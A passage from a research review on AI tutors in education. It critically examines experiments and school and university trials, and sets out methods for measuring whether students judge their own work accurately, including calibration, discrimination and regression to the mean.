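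The evidence that guided hints improved performance is stronger. On the puzzle, people with the ordinary chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4, and those with guided hints did much better (d = 1.14, p = 0.002). The guided-hints group rarely pressed the buttons for hints or solutions, so most of the help came from the conversation. On the concept task, however, explaining back had a slightly larger estimated effect than guided hints.

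Only the other three versions offered summaries and quizzes, so the comparison was not quite fair to the ordinary chatbot. Those three versions may also have taken people longer to use. Eleftheriou and colleagues say that people who explained back finished the concept task faster, but the sign of their test statistic suggests the opposite. If they did take longer, the extra time could explain some of their higher marks.

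A self-assessment prompt also works only if learners respond to it. Some people thought the request to explain what they had understood was part of the AI's answer and did not realise they had to reply. In the contrastive version, people saw about 2.5 quiz questions per task and answered about 0.8.

### Teaching students to use an ordinary chatbot

Teachers can also train students to learn with a chatbot instead of changing how the chatbot responds. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. All students were treated the same in the first week. After that, some practised without AI, some used GPT-4o mini as they liked, and some used it after training in how to learn with it.

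The training presented the chatbot as a tutor that makes mistakes. It taught six habits:

- putting the reasoning before the answer
- asking for explanations of concepts
- asking for one hint at a time
- practising actively
- checking what the chatbot produced
- following the rules on when to use it

Students got weekly reminders. All of them took the quizzes and the final exam without help. They also rated their understanding of each topic from 1 to 10, and the researchers multiplied these ratings by ten to compare them with the students' scores.

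| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | Guided AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on fourth quiz | 50 | 57 | 73 |
| Bias on fourth topic | +17 | −14 | −1 |
| Score on final exam | 56 | 56 | 70 |
| Bias on final exam | +8 | −8 | +4 |
| Correlation of final self-rating with exam score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The guided group seems to have the best result in every row, and its correlation of 0.90 is very high. Students who had used AI without guidance rated themselves too low, unlike the Turkish students, who barely noticed that they had learned less.

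But the results cover only 37 students, and the guided group's average self-rating was not consistently closer to its scores in earlier weeks. On the third topic, it underrated itself by 7 points, while the group without AI overrated itself by 2. With about a dozen students in each group, the difference between correlations of 0.90 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. The higher exam score was not statistically significant either.

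The way Amanlou and colleagues formed the groups is a bigger problem. They balanced the groups by ability but did not randomise them. Later, they moved two students from the unrestricted group to the guided group because those students had used the chatbot in the recommended way, and moved two guided students the other way because they had not. Students who ask for hints without being told to may already be good at managing their learning. The researchers moved the students before looking at the scores, and they acknowledge that the comparison cannot show what the training caused.

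The training changed behaviour somewhat in the groups as originally assigned, where guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six habits per practice session, compared with 2.4 for unrestricted students. Even after the regrouping, guided students practised actively in only 26% of sessions and critically checked the chatbot's answers in 41%. It seems easier to get students to ask for reasoning than to get them to test themselves.

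A comparison of two first-year physics classes at a maritime academy in the United Arab Emirates found a larger difference in calibration. A class of 17 studied Newton's second law from a handout written by a GPT model, and a class of 20 used a handout based on a textbook. On a ten-question quiz, students with the AI handout averaged 6.65 correct answers and about 0.24 answers that were confident but wrong. Students with the textbook handout averaged 4.45 and 3.30.

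The researchers describe this as AI tutoring, but the students had only the handout and no devices, so they could not ask the AI anything. The result may show that one handout was clearer than the other. The students also took no test beforehand, so the classes may have differed from the start. The published counts of low-confidence answers are inconsistent.

### Showing learners how they use AI

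*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a different kind of feedback, which told learners how much of the work they had handed to the AI. The Help Tutor had given similar feedback on students' use of hints. In the August 2026 experiment, 704 adults practised fractions and then took an unassisted test. Most had a chatbot that gave guidance first and a full answer only if they explicitly asked for it.

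After each problem, some participants read a short three-part note that described what they had asked the chatbot for, what this meant for their own practice, and something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. A separate penalty cut the points for a right answer from 10 to 1 if they had asked for the full solution. Some participants got both the notes and the penalty.

The notes had a modest effect. People who had only the chatbot asked for the full answer on 18% of problems, compared with 13% for people who also got notes. Across all the groups with AI, notes raised unassisted test scores by about five percentage points. The researchers had predicted the direction of this effect and used a one-sided test (p = 0.030); the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. Cutting the points did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve scores.

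The notes seem mainly to have made people less likely to request full solutions on consecutive problems. After requesting one, people without notes requested another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with notes.

However, the notes did not significantly improve people's score predictions or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This may be because the instructions for the notes banned any comment on whether an answer was right, so learners found out how they had worked but not how well they had judged their work. They still used help more sensibly, unlike the chess players, who had used it against their own better judgement.

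The chatbot's design may also explain why, without any notes, people with AI did not do significantly worse on the test (62%) than people without it (65%). Fewer than 40% of those with AI ever asked for a full answer. Having to ask for an answer is a much weaker barrier than being refused one, but it may lead some people to try on their own first.

### Scoring what a tutor chooses to do

Researchers could study whether a tutor encourages self-assessment by looking at what it does at each point in a conversation, rather than waiting for students' results. *MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) provides a way to do this. It lists eleven moves that a coach can make to help students manage their own thinking. A coach can ask about the student's goal ("What are you trying to find?"), point to a possible contradiction ("Does that fit with what you said?"), suggest trying another approach,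 or ask what worked. Another move is to say nothing and let the student carry on.

To build the test, the researchers had GPT-5.1 write 1,015 conversations about maths problems between a coach and an imaginary student, who was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Before writing each conversation, GPT-5.1 planned which moves the coach should make in response to the student. The researchers then gave nine other models the problem and the conversation so far, and asked them to choose the coach's next move. A model scored a point if it chose the planned move.

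The table shows how often five of the moves were in the plan, and how often the four largest models chose them.

| Move | In the plan | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 41.7% | 6.6% |
| Ask what the student is unsure about | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| Ask how the student plans to solve it | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| Ask whether something is consistent | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Ask the student to look back on the result | 13.2% | 31.5% |

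The models had great difficulty staying silent, even though their instructions called for silence in about 35–50% of the coach's turns. The best model chose the planned move 39.5% of the time overall, which is lower than the 41.7% that a program that always stayed silent would have scored.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the large models intervened in 93.4% of turns, about 1.6 times as often as the 58.3% planned for the coach. Liu and colleagues write that current models intervene 6 to 10 times more than is appropriate, which these figures don't support. The larger figure may come from comparing turns without an intervention, which were about six times as common in the plan as with the models. Intervening 1.6 times as often as planned could still do harm if the extra interventions come just when a student is about to notice a mistake.

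The test also assumes the plan was right. Two experts agreed that a sample of 30 conversations followed their plans, but this doesn't show that experienced teachers would have planned the same moves. Sometimes several moves would have been reasonable, but the scoring accepts only one. Silence is also easier to justify in theory than in a chat window, where a student who sends a message usually expects a reply. All nine models were open-weight, so the strongest commercial models of late 2026 may do better.

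The more serious gap for self-assessment is that the model must choose from eleven moves, none of which tells students whether they are right. The first tutor's reply in the fractions example, "That's wrong," isn't on the list. A model could therefore do well on this test and still mark every answer immediately in normal use. To detect that, researchers would need to let tutors reply freely and count how often they judged an answer before the student assessed it.

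### What students do with guiding tutors

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations from university courses in biochemistry, medical sciences, data science and computer science. In 400 of them, students used optional tools that guided them with questions, hints or structured practice. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted AI assistant for all their coursework. GPT-5 classified what the students were doing, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

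Students were mainly looking for answers in 66.5% of conversations with the guiding tools and 92% of those with the unrestricted assistant. They were mainly exploring ideas in 15.5% of conversations with the guiding tools and 2% of those with the assistant. The guiding tools may have helped, but students still used them mostly to get answers. The courses also differed in subject and in how they used AI, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

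Kobler and colleagues also scored how often students resisted guidance, from 0 if they always went along with it to 1 if they always responded to hints by demanding the answer. Ignoring a hint counted as half a demand. The average was about 0.23 for both kinds of tool, so students ignored or rejected fewer than half of the hints, although the paper concludes that they systematically avoided guidance.

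Two of the tools were tutors in the same biochemistry course. The first asked questions but gave an answer if a student insisted. The second, introduced later in the semester, was meant to ask only guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Conversations with the stricter tutor were longer (14.5 messages compared with 9), but students resisted it about twice as much (0.33 compared with 0.16). The strictness could have caused this, but students were also closer to their final exams and may have had less patience with any tutor.

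Timing mattered for the other optional tools too. On average, nearly half of a tool's use for the semester fell in its busiest week, and for the stricter biochemistry tutor it was almost 60%. Students' messages also became shorter around assessments. A tutor that gradually reduces its help over several weeks is of little use to a student who first opens it just before the exam. The unrestricted assistant was part of weekly coursework, and students spread their use of it more evenly, but they were even more likely to use it for answers.

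Asking students whether they like a tutor would not reveal how they use it. Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 100 conversations from another collection, in which students learning to write in English had rated ChatGPT's replies. The students' satisfaction had almost no relationship to whether they were exploring or looking for answers (r = −0.02).

However, students who look for an answer aren't always avoiding work. The tool for medical sciences gave students past exam questions and then feedback on their answers. It got the lowest score for learning-oriented conversation, slightly below even the unrestricted assistant, although students were using it to test themselves, as its designers intended. Students who attempt a question before asking for the answer can find out what they don't know, which they probably wouldn't if they pasted in the question and copied the solution.

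## Field trials of AI tutors in schools and universities

Conversation logs show how students use an AI tutor, but not what they can later do without it. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied how AI tutors affected learning in ordinary schools and university courses. They mostly measured test scores and grades, which are better evidence of what students learned than of whether students knew what they had learned.

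### NUMI: an AI tutor and a rule about when to move on

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the mathematics platform NUMI with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In March 2026, students spent one lesson watching a short video and practising a topic. About a week later they took a four-question test, with two questions on their own topic and two on a topic that only other students had practised.

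The researchers randomly assigned each student's topic, whether the student had AI help, and whether the student had to follow a "mastery" rule. Students without AI saw a worked solution when they got a question wrong. Students with AI could sometimes click a button for help getting started, and then had to choose between two possible first steps. After their first mistake, the AI led them through the solution step by step.

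Students under the mastery rule had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. After three questions, the others learned how many they had got right and decided whether to keep practising.

Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the AI and the rule to work best together. A student who can move on after a mistake has little reason to find out what went wrong. The rule gives them a reason, and because the next question is new, getting through the last one with help is not enough. The AI is meant to make the time after a mistake more useful than guessing again would be.

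Without AI, the rule did not improve learning. Students under it attempted 4.6 more questions in the first exercise than students who chose when to stop, but got only 1.2 more right. They were 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row, yet did no better a week later. This suggests that a short run of right answers is poor evidence of lasting learning, though students could easily take it as proof. It doesn't show that the students who chose when to stop chose well, because the extra practice may have been ineffective.

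After a mistake, students under the rule who had AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right than those without it, and needed about one fewer attempt to reach a right answer. They also took almost three minutes longer to get there, which Oreopoulos and colleagues call a "productive slowdown". The researchers acknowledge that the AI also affected who made mistakes in the first place, which weakens the comparison. The extra time may also have contributed to the gains, since no group spent three more minutes studying the worked solution instead.

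A week later, 40.2% of the students with both the AI and the rule correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those with the rule alone (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the other topic, as you would expect if the AI had helped them learn the material they practised. The three-point gain is small, but one lesson of practice without the AI or the rule raised the share of correct answers on this type of question by only about four points.

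The more direct test of the theory is whether the AI helped more with the rule than without it. The estimates suggest it did, but most are too imprecise to be conclusive. NUMI also ran slowly early in the week, which probably hindered the students with AI most, because they exchanged more messages with the platform.

A much longer trial in the same state followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years and also found small gains. *One Click Away* (2026) reports that students randomly assigned to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics over a school year. Khanmigo coached students without giving them answers. But according to Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, access to Khanmigo did not improve performance beyond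 what Khan Academy practice achieved alone. NUMI's AI stepped in automatically after a mistake, so students did not have to ask for its questions.

### Goblins and the Maryland assistant

Jing Liu, who directs a centre for educational data science at the University of Maryland, led two studies released in October 2026. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted them to appear together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

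One study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to a mathematics practice site called Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped students by text, voice and virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. That difference would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

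Goblins may not have caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned students to use it more. Keen students may have practised more and would have done better anyway. The bias could also run the other way, since the project encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. The more notable result may be that half the students reached two problems a week. Barshay notes that only about 5% of students typically use educational software as much as its makers recommend, although only 6% of students met a stricter standard of half an hour a week on Goblins.

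The Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, did use random assignment. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, and randomly chose half the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course sites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and drew on materials the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor.

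The table shows the estimated effects of access in standard deviations, comparing sections of the same course.

| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 |
| Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments, quizzes) | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, the estimated fall was 0.29 and less certain (p < 0.10). Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, the first in their families to attend university, as for other students. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced learning activities already in the course.

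The assistant is unlikely to have caused the average loss of 0.37 standard deviations by itself, because few students used it. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that 15% of students in the study used the assistant. If that means 15% of those with access, and the assistant affected nobody else, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to produce the average loss. If it means 15% of all students, including those without access, the share among those with access could be about 30%, but users' grades would still have had to fall by about 1.2 standard deviations.

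Differences between instructors may explain some of the gap. With only 15 instructors in each group, stricter markers could have ended up in one group by chance. Instructors who add an assistant may also change how they teach, and one who sets fewer online quizzes will automatically have less recorded participation. The result is a good reason not to assume that adding an assistant is harmless, but it is weaker evidence that using the assistant made students learn less. The university has held off on a wider release.

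Only 0.7% of students' requests to the assistant sought feedback on something they had done, while about 74% sought information, explanations or solutions. Students at the University of Queensland also showed little interest in asking an optional chatbot about their drafts. An assistant that gives feedback only when asked will have few chances to improve how students judge their work.

### LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message

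In a smaller trial, students who got the first question in a unit wrong were given help without having to ask. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, ran the trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Some students got a written hint. Others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

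The table shows how often students then succeeded.

| Task after the support | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any of the follow-up attempts | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The large advantage of tutoring on the same question is unsurprising, since students had just discussed it. Performance on the next topic is a better test of learning, and there LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points (95% credible interval −1.4 to +12.4). The estimated probability that LearnLM was better was 93.6%, which is encouraging, but there may be no difference. The evidence that supervised LearnLM beat written hints is much stronger.

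The human tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often changed messages because of pace (44.3% of edits), as LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after students had lost patience. The trial compared tutors working alone with tutors supervising LearnLM, so it cannot show how LearnLM would have done unsupervised.

LearnLM was instructed to guide students to find their own mistakes, which could give them practice in checking their work. But the platform had told them that their answer was wrong before LearnLM began guiding them. One tutor recalled that when LearnLM tried to explore why an answer was right, students would say, "No, I've got it." These remarks were self-assessments, and some must have been correct. Comparing them with the students' answers on the next topic would have shown how often they were.

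### Encouragement and guidance in a Chilean econometrics course

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two experiments in one undergraduate econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built an assistant within ChatGPT from old lecture notes, problem sets and exams, and every student could use it. Before the 2025 midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students got three emails encouraging them to try it. Before the final exam, half of the students, chosen in a new random draw, got three emails on how to learn with it.

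The guidance emails contained prompts for students to paste into the assistant. One was an instruction to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer, ask diagnostic questions and have the student complete each next step. Another was a request for five practice questions without solutions, with the assistant correcting the student's answers.

The table shows how the emails changed students' use of the assistant and their exam grades. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

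| | Encouragement (midterm) | Guidance (final exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Share who used the assistant | +11 points | +11 points |
| Exam grade, in standard deviations | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| 95% confidence interval for grade | −0.17 to +0.28 | +0.02 to +0.41 |

Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final exam by nearly 13 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, guidance added five points on the open questions and almost nothing on the multiple-choice questions. This fits the emphasis on working through problems step by step.

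Gallegos concludes that learning gains come more from guidance on using an assistant than from adopting one. The experiment supports the claim that the guidance emails helped, but it does not establish that they helped more than encouragement, because the two intervals overlap a great deal and the exams were different.

The emails may also have worked partly because students learned from them what to revise. The course's coordinators sent them and named particular topics, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit and logit models. A student could reasonably have taken this as a clue about the exam and studied those topics without opening the assistant. Gallegos says, correctly, that the emails did not introduce new course content, but two days before an exam it helps to know which existing content to study. A fairer comparison would have sent both groups the same list of topics.

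The guidance came close to teaching self-assessment. The last email warned students about "overconfidence" and told them to verify the assistant's answers, but the prompt it supplied had the assistant solve a problem and then check its own solution. None of the three prompts had students say how sure they were or judge an answer before the assistant corrected it.

### The Stanford review

Trials like these are still rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University review published in November, identified 52 papers whose methods could test whether AI caused a change in education.

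The number of such papers is growing quickly. A March review with the same main title (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 among more than 800 papers, and no high-quality causal study of students in American schools. The November update added five, but it covered only papers published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the later NUMI, Khanmigo and Maryland papers.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that the update found some uses of AI more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. In March, Fesler and colleagues found mixed effects once students worked without AI, and more promise in tutors that reason step by step than in general-purpose tools. The evidence for teachers seems clearer. According to *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026), the benefits include saving teachers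 time and helping them give better feedback, but evidence that students learn more is harder to find.

This section examines a handful of studies rather than averaging the results of many. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 research syntheses on AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Pooling weak studies does not remove their weaknesses, and an average would also hide the differences between a tutor that steps in after a mistake and one that most students never open.

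Some of these results will become outdated quickly. The Maryland assistant used a model that was already old in 2025, and newer ones explain things better and make fewer mistakes. But better explanations would not help students who never open the assistant, nor would they remove all the extra time in the NUMI trial, which came partly from asking students to think.

### What the scores can show about calibration

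None of these six studies, counting Gallegos's two experiments as one, reports a measure of calibration among its main findings. The NUMI trial measured progress, practice, recovery from mistakes and delayed test scores. The LearnLM trial counted right answers, and the findings reported from the Goblins and Khanmigo studies concern test scores and use. Liu and colleagues also surveyed students at Maryland, but they highlight answers about how often students contacted their instructors. Gallegos stapled a survey to each exam asking students how useful the assistant was, but not what mark they expected.

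Measuring calibration requires students' expected scores as well as their actual scores. Suppose that students in the NUMI trial had expected, on average, to get half of the delayed questions on the first exercise right. Those with the mastery rule alone got 37% right, so their bias (expected minus actual score) would have been +13 points. Those who also had AI got 40% right, so their bias would have been +10. But if the AI's help had raised their expectations to 60%, their bias would have been +20, and they would have learned more but judged their knowledge less accurately. The Turkish students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the control group when they had not, which shows that expectations can change separately from scores.

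A fall in scores is no easier to interpret, because the Maryland students may have known they were learning less or may have been surprised by their lower grades.

Scores from unassisted tests are still useful as a standard for checking students' expectations, which scores earned with the AI's help cannot provide. A gain in knowledge may also make students better judges over time. León and colleagues found that students who knew more about a subject overestimated their work less, but this was a correlation across studies, so a teacher cannot use it to determine whether a particular tutor has had this effect.

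Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that future tutors could ask students how confident they are before giving feedback. In the NUMI trial, about six in ten students missed the delayed question on the first exercise they had practised, even when they had both the AI and the rule. Their scores did not distinguish those who knew they were guessing, and so had a reason to go back to the topic, from those who felt sure of their answers.

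## How to measure whether an AI tutor improves self-assessment

Researchers can add any of several measures of self-assessment to trials like these. However, an AI tutor could improve the results on some of these measures without making learners better at judging their own work.

### Questionnaires about feedback

Questionnaires are the easiest option. Zhan (2022) developed a feedback literacy scale with 555 university students. Its six dimensions are eliciting, processing, enacting, appreciation, readiness and commitment. Scores rise with students' motivation to learn, but *Measurement of Student Feedback Literacy Using a Quantitative Self-Assessment Survey* (2025), a thesis that adapted the scale for Australian students, found only a modest relationship with grades.

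In *Measuring what learners do in feedback*, Dawson, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared six published scales, including Zhan's and one by Song (2022), and found that on these scales students mainly report beliefs about feedback and their own abilities. Song asks how much students trust the people who give them feedback and how important they think feedback is. If researchers adapted these questions to AI, a student who came to trust an AI tutor too much could get a higher score.

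Dawson and colleagues therefore wrote a scale about behaviour. Students rate how often they do 24 things, from "never" to "always", in five areas: seeking feedback, making sense of it, using it, giving it to others, and managing their emotions. One statement is "I make use of critical comments even if they are difficult to receive", quoted in the University of Melbourne's *The Feedback Literacy Behaviour Scale (FLBS)*.

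The scale is an improvement, but students still report their own behaviour, which Dawson and colleagues list as a limitation. They tested it on 350 students, 322 of whom answered again four weeks later. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.58 to 0.66 (the paper's text gives a slightly wider range). That is adequate for comparing large groups but too low to measure a change in one student reliably.

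The questions about seeking feedback are a bigger problem for a trial of AI tutors. A student who has a chatbot check every paragraph can truthfully say they seek feedback all the time. If that student has stopped judging the paragraphs first, their feedback literacy score would rise as they became more dependent on the chatbot.

Researchers know that questionnaires have limits. *A systematic review of feedback literacy scales* (2026) examined 17 and recommended direct tests or more behavioural indicators. Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Feedback*, report on a workshop where 50 researchers discussed AI feedback. Participants considered reliance on self-report a problem and saw more promise in logs of what students do.

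### Revisions, and judgements of other people's work

Logs can show that a student read a comment and changed a sentence, but the number of changes is a poor measure of judgement, because a student who accepts every suggestion will make more changes than one who rejects the bad ones. Researchers could plant a few wrong comments among the right ones, then subtract the share of wrong comments a student acts on from the share of right ones. A student who acts on 80% of both would score zero, having shown no ability to tell them apart. Researchers would have to correct the planted errors afterwards. The test would also measure only how well students judge faults that someone else has pointed out.

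Students can also judge sample work that experts have already assessed. This tests evaluative judgement directly, and everyone can judge the same samples, so differences in the students' own writing don't affect the comparison. But most of the first-year students Nicol and McCallum studied ranked their classmates' essays correctly but put their own in the wrong place, an error that a trial using only other people's work would have missed.

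To measure self-assessment, researchers have to ask students to judge their own work and compare those judgments with an independent standard. Bias and absolute error, defined at the start, measure the difference for a whole test or essay, but they don't show whether a student knows which parts are wrong.

### Discrimination: knowing which answers are wrong

Discrimination is the chance that a student is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if the student is always more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and 0.5 if their confidence distinguishes the two no better than chance.

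Suppose three students each answer five questions and say how sure they are, from 0 to 100. All three get questions 1, 2 and 4 right.

| Question | Result | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90 | 60 | 98 |
| 2 | Right | 80 | 60 | 96 |
| 3 | Wrong | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | Right | 50 | 60 | 94 |
| 5 | Wrong | 40 | 60 | 87 |
| Average confidence | | 64 | 60 | 93 |
| Bias (score is 60%) | | +4 | 0 | +33 |
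| Discrimination | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ada's three right answers and two wrong ones form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In five of them, she was more confident in the right answer. In the sixth, her confidence was 50 for question 4, which she got right, and 60 for question 3, which she got wrong. Her discrimination is therefore 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

Ben has no bias, because he expected to get 60% right and did. But he gave every answer the same confidence, so all six pairs are ties and his discrimination is 0.5. If he has time to check two answers before handing in the test, his ratings can't help him choose which two. Cleo is very overconfident, but she would choose the right two because her lowest ratings are on the questions she got wrong. She may still not check them, since she is 87% sure of one of them. Students need low bias to judge when to stop working, but they also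 need good discrimination to choose what to work on.

Psychologists call this measure the area under the type 2 ROC curve. *The future of metacognition research* notes that it does not depend on whether someone generally gives high or low ratings, which is why Cleo can score 1. But how well someone performs the task does affect the score.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this ability on large existing datasets, all from tasks with two possible answers. Scores on all 17 fell when Rahnev corrupted some of the confidence ratings, as they should on a valid measure. But discrimination as defined here rose considerably when the task became easier. An AI tutor that teaches students more of the subject may therefore raise their discrimination even if they are no better at using what they know to judge themselves.

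One remedy is to divide a measure of how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones by a measure of how well they do the task. Psychologists call the result metacognitive efficiency. Rahnev found that ratios like this were much less affected by difficulty, though they slightly overcorrected. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found that corrected measures still depended somewhat on performance. It makes sense to report both the corrected and uncorrected figures. A student who is better at telling right answers from wrong ones because they know more can still find their mistakes more easily, but the tutor may have achieved that just by teaching the subject.

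The measures are also noisy. Rahnev computed each one twice for the same people, from different halves of their answers. With 50 answers, the two results correlated at only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.86 for 100 answers. Results from different days agreed less well. A 20-question quiz is therefore too short for ranking students by their discrimination, although an average over a few hundred students could still be informative.

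### The Kruger–Dunning dispute

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves most. On their logic test, according to PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), the lowest-scoring quarter of students averaged 10 out of 20 and the highest-scoring quarter averaged 17, but both groups thought they had got about 14. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills weak students lack are the same ones they would need to see their mistakes.

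These figures could have another explanation. If everyone guesses 14 whatever their score, those who got 10 will be four too high and those who got 17 will be three too low, even though the best students know no more about their own performance than the worst. PsyPost also describes a simulation that produced the same pattern from random data for 1,154 invented people.

Another problem is that researchers usually sort people by their test score, then subtract the same score from their estimate to calculate the error. Anyone who was unlucky on the test is more likely to land in the bottom group and to look overconfident. Critics call using the score twice double-dipping, as Dunning acknowledges in a reply in The Psychologist. Researchers can avoid this by sorting people by one set of questions and calculating their errors on another.

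In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 students and graduates solve 48 visual puzzles to establish their skill and then 90 more to measure their self-assessment. The less skilled still overestimated themselves more, so double-dipping cannot be the whole explanation. But weaker participants were less confident in their answers than stronger ones, contrary to the popular stereotype. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though no worse than their knowledge of the puzzles would predict. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from differences in performance and is a statistical artefact.

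Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) reached a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, based on two studies of about 4,000 people each. They compared two mathematical models in which people start with a belief about their ability and adjust it according to how many answers they think they got right. This alone makes weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves, because everyone's estimate stays fairly close to where it started. One model assumes that everyone is equally good at recognising a right answer. The other assumes that weak performers are worse at it, and it fitted the data better for both grammar and logical reasoning.

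Both papers found that weak performers have more trouble telling whether an answer is right, but they disagree about whether this causes the overestimation. Other researchers are more sceptical. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reanalysed data on self-assessed intelligence and again found no evidence for the effect. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a study by Chris Dawson and David de Meza, who corrected test scores for luck and found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident.

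Researchers can test a tutor without settling this, but they must avoid using the same exam both to group students and to measure their errors. León, Vallejo and Nelson (2021) ran into this problem in *Variability In The Accuracy Of Self-Assessments Among Low, Moderate, And High Performing*. They taught 63 students at the University of Jaén to use the teacher's rubric and had them predict their exam marks. On average, the students predicted 6.75 out of 10 and got 6.62, but those who failed had overestimated by 1.99 points and the top group had underestimated by 0.81. The averages certainly hide large individual errors. It is less clear how much failing students overestimate in general, because only eight students failed and the exam that put them in that group was also used to calculate their errors.

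### Regression to the mean

Double-dipping misleads researchers because of regression to the mean, the same drift towards the average that complicated the results on AI comments and school essays. Regression to the mean can also make a useless tutor look effective. If a school gives an AI tutor to everyone who overestimated their score on one test, many of them will overestimate by less on the next test even if the tutor has no effect.

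The expected size of the effect is easy to calculate if errors are about equally spread out on both tests. A student's expected error on the second test is the group's average error plus *r* times the student's distance from that average on the first test, where *r* is the correlation between errors on the two tests. If the average error is +4 and *r* is 0.5, a student who overestimated their score by 20 points on the first test should overestimate it by about 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 points on the second. The student's error would shrink by eight points without any teaching.

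A randomly assigned comparison group, like the one Liebenow and colleagues had, lets researchers account for this drift. Researchers who want to know whether a tutor most helps learners who judge their own work poorly should also use a separate test to identify those learners.

### When scores rise but expectations don't

Bias can also shrink because students learned the subject. If students expect 70 and score 50, their bias is +20. A tutor that raises their scores to 65 cuts the bias to +5, even if they expect 70 on every test. Their expectation is now more accurate, which may be useful, but they have not become better at judging their own work. If they scored 50 on a harder test, their bias would be +20 again.

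An easy test has a similar effect. A student who scores 95 out of 100 can't overestimate by more than five points. Researchers should therefore always publish expected and actual scores separately, so readers can see which one changed.

Researchers could also include questions on a topic that no group has studied. All groups should do about equally badly on these, so any difference in bias would have to come from the students' expectations. If students who had used an AI tutor expected to do much better than the others, the tutor would have made them more confident in general.

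### Unreliable marks, and comparative judgement

Learners' self-assessments can be checked against a clear standard when the questions are short and have right answers. For essays, the standard is usually one teacher's mark, and teachers disagree to varying degrees. In the Jaén study, five teachers used the rubric to mark five exams and agreed almost perfectly (0.962, where 1 is perfect agreement), but five exams are very few and the questions were closely tied to the course content. Teachers often agree much less on open-ended essays.

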